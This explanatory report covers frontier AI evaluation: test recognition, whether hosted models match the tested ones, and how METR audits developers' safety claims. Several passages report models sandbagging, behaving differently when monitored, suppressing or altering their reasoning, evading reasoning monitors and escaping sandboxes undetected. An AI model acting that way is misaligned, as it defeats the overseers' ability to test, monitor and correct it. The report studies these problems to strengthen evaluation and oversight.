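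Test recognition is harder to deal with because it can distort results even when the developer does everything right. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that it recognised a test about 13 per cent of the time, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this recognition, its behaviour got worse in some tests. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of the improvement.

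Readers may also interpret a good score differently if they know how often the model recognised the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But in 52 per cent of these cases, its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the cases without the threat. Readers need both figures, and OpenAI includes them in its playbook.

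Newer models make this check less reliable. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes examples of deliberate underperformance, and the model sometimes wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was monitoring it. When asked to change what its reasoning showed, the model complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

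GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings come from OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. The new models did slightly worse on some biological tests. They might know a little less, but the blogger worries that they may be holding back, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

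AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. Without writing down any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also recognise a test without writing that down. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they anticipated. To test whether models could leave things out of their reasoning, AISI told them to do so, so the results don't show how often models do it unprompted.

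A safety report that finds few problems is ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to hide them.

### Whether behavioural tests can support broad safety claims

Seth and Sankarapu generalise from this ambiguity. Laws and codes increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Behavioural tests can't supply this evidence, they argue, because a model with a hidden objective can pass the same tests as a model without one.

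The argument is sound for a model that never reveals a hidden objective during testing, but if a model sometimes does, testing still provides evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in 1 per cent of tests. It would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so after 300 clean results the regulator's estimate should fall to about half a per cent. If such a model would never reveal its objective, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which is false if they share a feature that lets the model recognise them as tests. The regulator has no good way to measure the rate of revealing from clean results, and recent evidence on test recognition suggests that it is falling. The paper's "cannot" is too strong for every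 model, but it is becoming more accurate for the newest ones.

The claim about what governance demands is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, codes and similar documents and judged what kind of access to a model each one implicitly assumes, but they checked only four against the original legal text. They also accept that a developer's own documentation may satisfy the letter of a law. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, which is not the same as proving that a model has no hidden objective. The gap they describe is therefore partly a shortfall from what the law requires and partly a shortfall from what people hope it achieves.

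Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One source is a probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a property such as deception from the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if only one response in a thousand is deceptive, about ten out of eleven flags will be false alarms. Researchers also have to train a probe on known examples of deception, so it may miss unfamiliar kinds. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods could become another kind of weak evidence that only looks rigorous. They would combine probes with disabling parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and with comparing the model before and after safety training. If the combination fails in trials, they propose that governments ask developers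 to support narrower claims.

A developer can also narrow its claim without waiting for the law. It could state that its monitors would catch a model trying to act on a hidden objective, instead of stating that the model has none. Testers can check this directly by telling the model to evade the monitors, as AISI did in its sandbox test. Seth and Sankarapu think this answers a different question, because it concerns the safeguards and not the model, but behavioural tests can help to answer it. The results so far are not encouraging. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. However, AISI's monitor had access only to the models' actions, not their reasoning, and it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

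## Making sure the model a cloud host serves is the model that was tested

AISI ran its sandbox tests on specific versions of models, with settings and safeguards that it chose. When a company rents one of these models from a cloud host, AISI's results apply only if the host's version, settings and safeguards are much the same. The company gets the model's name and its output, but usually can't see what the host is running.

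Ordinary software has less of this problem, because a version number or hash identifies the program a security finding is about. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that a hosted model is a service that includes weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings and software. The host can change any of these without changing the name. They call a safety claim "unbound" when nobody can later recover which configuration it was about. An unbound claim may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether today's service is safe.

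### How the two come apart

Hosts often compress a model's weights to lower precision, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. Similar capability scores, like those of the two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron, do not guarantee that the compressed model is as safe as the original. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six small models. In nine versions, the quality of ordinary answers held up while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a Llama model with a billion parameters, whose quality score rose.

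A host that checked only quality would probably have approved all nine. Milder compression, to about five bits per weight or more, changed refusals by less than 3 points. The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters. Compression may harm frontier models less, but a host can't know that without repeating the safety tests.

The developer may also change the weights by training the model further. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with its users. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so people who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still held.

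Sometimes the public never gets the model behind a published score. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. It ranked second, but the version Meta released for download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it some days later. Meta had mentioned that its entry was an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

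A host can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. It can add a system prompt (hidden text placed before the user's message) or use different filters (separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers). If a developer tested its model with filters and a host serves it without them, the developer's figures for harmful answers no longer apply.

Routing, in which a host sends some requests to a cheaper model to save money or cope with heavy demand, is harder to notice. The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls "shadow APIs". The study found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers and tested 24 model endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model) at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash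 scored 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

Some of the resellers' harmfulness scores were well below the official model's and others were nearly twice as high, so a safety researcher using a reseller could wrongly judge the official model safe or unsafe. Resellers are the least transparent part of the market, and their failure rate is weak evidence of how the large cloud hosts behave.

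Finally, the host's software can have faults. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking hosted models, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its own service had prevented the model from choosing the most likely next word and had gone unnoticed for weeks.

Even organisations that specialise in comparing models may not know exactly what they are comparing. The French government's public comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), can't verify whether a closed model's answer comes from the model alone or involves routing and other processing. Some hosts may also serve the site compressed versions of models without disclosing this. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosts serving openly available models, lists the same uncertainty as a threat to its results.

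### What a host receives and checks before offering a model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build the models into their own products. The documentation must help these companies understand what the model can and can't do. It must also cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, licence and types of training data. The Act's list of required items does not include safety test results.

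A cloud host may not be entitled to this documentation. Developers must provide it to companies that integrate a model into an AI system, and a host that only passes requests to a model doesn't clearly do that. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A host may therefore have little more than the public system card for test results, unless its contract with the developer provides for more.

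The large hosts' own safety frameworks don't necessarily cover the other companies' models they serve. Amazon's 2025 framework covers frontier models developed by Amazon, and Google DeepMind wrote Google's for its own models, so customers can't read either as a promise about another company's model in the same catalogue. Customers who want assurance that the hosted model is the one described in the system card need to get it in the contract.

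Hosts sometimes apply their own judgement. In August 2025, Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 on its Azure cloud only as a limited preview because of safety concerns, according to *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025). A preview limits how many customers can use a model while the host looks into it, but it doesn't establish that the hosted version matches the one xAI tested.

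A useful acceptance check can take as few as 100 requests. Suppose the developer reports that its model refuses 97 per cent of harmful requests. The smallest drop among Kadadekar's nine cases, 12 percentage points, would leave a damaged copy refusing 85 per cent. The host sends its copy 100 new harmful requests of the same kind and rejects the copy if it answers eight or more. This rule would wrongly reject a faithful copy about 1 per cent of the time and wrongly accept the damaged one about as often. The host should run the check with its own system prompt and filters, because its customers will get those too.

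This kind of check works only for behaviour that is easy to count. A host can't easily repeat a test in which experts spent weeks trying to get a model's help with a weapon, so to rely on that result it has to establish that it is serving the model that was tested.

### What hashes and manifests can establish

A host can compare hashes to check that it has downloaded the right weights, but some changes to a service don't alter the weights file.

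| Change | Does the hash of the weights change? |
|---|---|
| Compression | Yes |
| Further training | Yes, unless the host stores the changes in a separate file |
| New system prompt | No |
| Different filters | No |
| Routing to another model | No; the right file may sit unused |
| Mistake in the host's software | No |

The check therefore detects wrong downloads well, but not most of what happens afterwards. It also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. If an honest host compresses a model, the hash changes, and the host needs either new test results for the new file or a good argument that the old ones still apply.

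A manifest can cover more, because it is a machine-readable file that can list the hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software alongside the test results for that combination. Wasi and colleagues compare their version to a software bill of materials, a list of components supplied with a program so that buyers can audit the program without seeing its source code. These lists spread partly because the US government began to require them from its suppliers, and Wasi and colleagues hope that large buyers will require manifests for AI.

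A signature on a manifest shows that the manifest hasn't been altered, but not that its claims are true. Wasi and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors rerun the tests on the same hashed data. They also propose withdrawing certificates when monitoring shows that the live model departs from the certified values. This second measure matters more for hosting, because a host can run a different model from the one described in an unaltered, accurate manifest.

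OpenAI's interface has returned a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which is something like a configuration label. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The number of different fingerprints per name ranged from 37 to 223, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 19 per cent of any model's answers. This was true even of names that include a date, which researchers widely treat as fixed versions.

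Many of these changes may be harmless, such as a move to a different set of chips. But OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the label means, so an evaluator who sees a new one can't tell whether to repeat the tests. OpenAI is also phasing out the label, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Customers who can't inspect the host's files can still study the model's answers. Asking the model what it is is of little use, because models can often name their model family but rarely their size or numerical precision, and a host can add the instruction "You are LLaMA" to the system prompt.

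A better method is to compare many answers from the host with many answers from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took 25 short passages from Wikipedia, asked for a continuation of each, and collected about ten continuations per passage from each source. They scored the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The distance between the host and the trusted copy is then:

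D = S(host, host) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(host, copy)

S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt. If the host runs the same model as the trusted copy, its answers resemble the copy's as much as they resemble one another, and D is close to zero. If it runs a different model, its answers resemble the copy's less, and D grows. To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the tester calculates it many times for pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy.

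In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed significantly from those produced by Meta's weights. Perplexity failed for all four models tested and Amazon for three of four, while Microsoft's Azure passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, which also passed.

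These results are now out of date as a description of the hosts, and a failed test didn't show what was wrong. Compression, a hidden watermark or a wrongly applied setting could each cause a failure. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (April 2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tried to defeat such methods. They trained classifiers to tell the answers of compressed models from those of the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The similarity test detected compression in larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, it flagged the host no more often than it would flag an honest one. Benchmark scores didn't help much either, since most compressed models scored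 about the same as the originals.

They had more success with log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each word. These are sensitive to small changes in the weights, but 4 of the 11 services they surveyed didn't provide them, and a host that wants to avoid scrutiny can withhold them.

Honest hosts also differ from one another. They use different system prompts and different temperatures (the temperature controls how random the answers are), usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026) is a test designed to allow for this. The tester runs the claimed model on its own computer and scores how surprising each of the host's answers is:

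z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

A temperature change shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero. An answer written by a different model tends to stand out at any temperature. The tester counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the host if it finds more than the claimed model would produce under a range of legitimate settings.

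When about 20 of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent at each of 26 endpoints with no substitution. Two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected no substitutions once the researchers had adjusted them to tolerate the same legitimate settings.

The test has two gaps that matter for safety. It accepts weights compressed to 8 bits, so a pass doesn't show that the host serves the model at the precision the developer tested. In one setting, it also never detected when a tenth of the answers came from an older release of the same model, which would matter to a customer relying on the newer release's safety results.

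Both methods need a copy of the weights, so most outsiders can't use them on closed models. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a test of hosts serving DeepSeek's models, points out that running a trusted copy can be expensive even for open models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, avoids needing the weights by using the developer's own service as the reference. The test prompts the model for a random number, a colour, an animal or the result of a coin flip, in four languages. Models are bad at answering randomly, and each tends to give its own particular answers.

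Bruckner collected these answers from 165 models for about $34. With the full set of questions and a cut-off that makes both kinds of error equally common, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors. With about 120 questions, both error rates were 10.6 per cent. In 10 of 34 comparisons between two hosts of supposedly the same model, the answers differed as much as those of different models. The test doesn't work on models that always reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o-series, because the reasoning obscures the direct response that the test measures.

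All of these tests are weaker against a host that expects them, because it can watch for test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner argues that everyday questions are hard to tell from normal traffic. That is probably true of one question, but a hundred requests for random numbers from one account would look odd. A tester would have to spread the requests over many accounts and mix them with ordinary use.

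### Moonshot's comparison of hosts serving Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models so other companies can host them, but it received complaints that the results varied. In November 2025, it sent the same 4,000 requests to its own service and more than a dozen others, and published the scores in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

The requests tested tool calls, in which a model asks a program to do something for it, such as run a search. Moonshot measured whether the model at each host called a tool on the same requests as the official service did, and whether its calls were in a valid format. For the first measure it used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the host's calls that the official service also made) with recall (the share of the official service's calls that the host also made):

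F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Because the model's answers vary, the official service averaged only 84 per cent when Moonshot compared it with itself. Moonshot therefore accepted any score above 80 per cent. The table gives some results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2.

| Service | Agreement with the official service (F1) | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 100% |
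| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM (serving software, run directly) | 80% or more | 76% |
| Together | 80% or more | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

Moonshot uses the first measure to check whether the host has deployed the model correctly, and the second to judge engineering quality. Neither shows which model the host is running. A low score could come from compression, a wrong setting or a faulty program. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K2, so it competes with the hosts it grades.

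vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces failures in the project's own open-source software, which many hosts use. In the first run on vLLM, Kimi K2 made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main fault was in how vLLM used the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the exact text the model expects. vLLM was leaving out the text that marks the start of the model's answer. It also garbled empty messages and rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format.

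After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. The weights were already correct, so comparing their hash would not have revealed the problem. Some of the remaining invalid calls were for tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service has an extra component that blocks such calls, so its perfect score depends on both the model and that component. A host without that component could score lower even if it served the published weights faithfully.

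The faults could distort a safety test, although none of these figures measure safety. An evaluator who tested Kimi K2's hacking skills through the broken setup would have found a model that could barely use tools, and might have concluded it was harmless. Anyone who then fixed the template would have had a much more capable model than the one the evaluator reported on.

Moonshot AI has since started doing part of the check before release. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, says that many anomalies came from hosts using the wrong settings, and that Moonshot now gives hosts early access to test models so that they can find faults before customers do. Moonshot's newer set of six checks includes image reading, long mathematical answers and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is affordable for a host but not for most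 customers. A developer worried about safety could add refusal tests to the same procedure.

### When the host cooperates

Identifying the model is much easier if the host discloses the random numbers it used to choose each token, because a checker with the same weights can then predict almost every token. In *DiFR*'s experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens match, and 300 tokens are enough to detect compression to 4 bits almost perfectly.

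This can be consistent with Cai and colleagues' finding that answers from hosts never exactly matched those from a local copy, even with the randomness turned off. If each token has a 98 per cent chance of matching, a 100-token answer matches in full only about 13 per cent of the time, and after one difference the two texts diverge. *DiFR* avoids this by giving the checker's copy of the model the host's answer and comparing one token at a time, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

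*FlashProve-Next*, a November 2026 proposal, would extend the check to parts of the service that customers never see. The host commits in advance to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. It then proves that a given answer came from that configuration, apart from deviations below a published limit. A trusted execution environment could provide similar evidence through a signed report from the chip.

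With either method, customers could check that the host is keeping to its declared configuration. To link that configuration to a safety test, the evaluator has to record the same commitment in its report, and the host has to make a new commitment whenever it changes a prompt or a filter. If OpenAI's fingerprints are typical, a large service changes its configuration far more often than anyone could repeat a full safety evaluation, so evaluators would also have to specify which changes leave their results valid.

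## How outside evaluators check a developer's assurances

An evaluator can learn a lot about what a model can do by testing it, but little about how the developer trained it or how earlier versions behaved. The evaluator has to ask the developer about these and find some way to judge the answers. One of the most detailed public accounts of this work is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

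### The sabotage report and the assurance checklist

Anthropic argued in its report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument rested mainly on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

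METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. A small team received the full report, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact, along with a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and data from earlier tests of the models. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. METR had its own measurements of the models' abilities, but it mostly criticised Anthropic's case rather than building a separate one.

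Early in the review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR wanted to make in its analysis. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR had first used such a checklist that summer when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The table paraphrases four of the assumptions in Anthropic's checklist.

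| Assumption | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its abilities in autonomy or AI research | Tests would understate what the model can do |
| The model doesn't do especially large amounts of computing between one visible token and the next | It could work out complex plans that nobody can read |
| Training didn't directly penalise the model for writing about scheming, deception or similar behaviour in its reasoning | It might have learned to leave such thoughts out |
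| Nobody saw the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and Anthropic ran monitoring that should have detected this | Low scores might be deliberate |

The last item is well designed because METR also asked about monitoring for deliberate underperformance. A company that never looked for it could truthfully report that it had seen none. Some other items require less. For one of them, Anthropic only has to confirm that it knows of no unusual reason why test results would be misleading, and an honest company could confirm that even if the results were misleading.

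METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so for most of the assumptions, the public does not know whether Anthropic confirmed them.

### Following up the answers

METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, and Anthropic changed its answer on one of them. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's staff and monitoring software check this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises the model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to keep the reasoning out of the text while still acting on it. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. After METR's request, it investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

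The correction affected one of the three main claims. METR thought that Opus 4 might be able to hide bad goals without writing them down, especially if training had encouraged this, and rated this a significant issue. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

METR does not explain Anthropic's first answer, which may have been an honest mistake. METR's question led to a correction because Anthropic went back and checked, then reported what it found. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR probably could not have refuted it, since METR mentions no access to the training records.

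Another question concerned effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. If a developer uses three times as much compute as before and its methods are twice as efficient, its effective compute has grown sixfold. Anthropic used an estimate of effective compute to help rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. It first gave METR a little information about how it made the estimate. Later it explained how it had estimated the gains from better training methods and said whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test matched forecasts made early in reinforcement learning.

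METR could not directly verify the estimates. A cloud host's invoices might have helped it check the amount of computing, which tripled in the example. But they couldn't have confirmed the twofold gain in efficiency, because evidence for that comes from the developer's own experiments.

For the remaining subjects, METR relied on what Anthropic sent, including evidence about the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring software and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. METR considered testing the monitors on its own recordings of misbehaviour, but decided after consulting Anthropic's researchers that the recordings were too different from what the monitors were designed to detect. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it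 had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the completed checklist and so could contradict it without knowing. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's answers.

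A single interview is weak evidence. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew of a discrepancy, interviewing one at random would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, assuming employees were candid. Fifteen interviews would raise the chance to 79 per cent. Volunteers are not a random sample, though, because an employee with something awkward to report might be more or less likely to come forward.

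METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, so that they could object to any answer they knew was wrong. This is a sensible check, but it leaves fewer employees who can be interviewed without having seen the answers. An evaluator could avoid this problem by doing the interviews first.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic had redacted. METR assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced secrecy and transparency reasonably, and whether any of the missing information affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked all of them. Of the redacted information, only the effective compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered to METR's assessment.

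Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. METR describes an informal understanding that Anthropic would review the text only for confidential information, not to approve its conclusions about risk.

### What companies could redact or block in 2026

METR's early agreements gave it far less freedom than this. It tested GPT-4 and Claude before March 2023 under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the organisation asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

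The 2025 review had a different weakness, which was that readers saw only METR's opinion of the final report. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic improved the report in response, and the published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. The published review gave the earlier totals but not the full list of issues, so readers couldn't see everything METR had first objected to.

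In 2026, METR began publishing reviews of both original and revised texts. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended that readers use its review of the earlier version. It again had access to the unredacted report. In the March review, it assessed the redactions by four criteria, as it had in 2025 (METR, 2026).

In May, METR reviewed part of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one when summarizing an internal survey. Anthropic's access terms evidently didn't prevent METR from publishing serious criticism.

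Anthropic summarised the confidential evidence in its report instead of printing it with redactions, so METR had no redactions to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A review of redactions can therefore miss the most important omissions, because a summary does not mark what was left out.

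METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose.

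The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading their private reports, the public would have seen a report on the remaining four and could have mistaken them for the whole group. METR doesn't state whether any company left.

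Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR would mention this only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. By that standard, METR noted every important redaction in the report, though it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text of the evaluation. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it was free to publish anything based only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

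The difference matters even if OpenAI never intended to use this right, because an evaluator who knows a company can block a finding may word it more gently, and readers can't tell when this has happened. The Frontier Risk Report avoided this problem in its final text, but a company that could leave silently still had some influence over what METR wrote earlier.

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR had access to data for about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

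According to excerpts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on training compute, and METR conducted about 15 interviews. They agreed on the scope of the interviews in advance and excluded especially sensitive topics. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers collected and analyzed data for the study, so METR depended on the company for some of its evidence.

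METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and could disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

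In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover.

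| METR's work | What METR could examine | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report review, 2025 | The unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Review it before publication |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Internal models with raw reasoning, confidential information from four companies | Remove its own confidential information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
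| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | The model with raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Block anything that depended on confidential information |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Remove any confidential information, but not the overall conclusions |
| Employee-level access, from October 2026 | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |

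Anthropic doesn't give every outside evaluator these terms. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, is in the lowest, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after it finishes its current review.

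### The four AI Assurance Levels

There are so many arrangements that a reader learns very little from the word "audit". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an auditor had to assume. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at METR.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says; the audit mainly covers one system for a limited time | The peak of current practice |
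| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, because the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, but the auditor still can't rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little; continuous checks let the auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

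The 2025 sabotage review fits best at AAL-1, although METR had more internal material than an outsider testing a public model. Important parts of METR's analysis depended on what Anthropic told it. The 2026 exercises come closer to AAL-2, because METR looked at whole companies and saw more of their internal data. Employee-level access could take this further if METR's staff can look things up themselves instead of waiting for the company to select documents.

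Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. An auditor who reads a company's logs can't rule out that somebody altered them. To rule that out, the auditor would need records that the company can't falsify, and the systems for producing such records of compute use still exist mostly as designs.

The levels describe how confident the auditor can be, not how much a reader can check. In the August to October study, METR saw far more than it had in 2025, but the public saw less of the evidence behind the conclusion. A reader of a heavily redacted AAL-2 audit would have good reason to believe the auditor was well informed, but would still have to trust its judgement.

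An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion automatically if an important assumption stops being true. The checklist would be a good start for this list. For example, if Anthropic later penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, anyone relying on METR's review would know which part to reconsider.

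### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an accurate audit does little for safety if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to outside findings. It covered 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that might point to a credible safety hazard.

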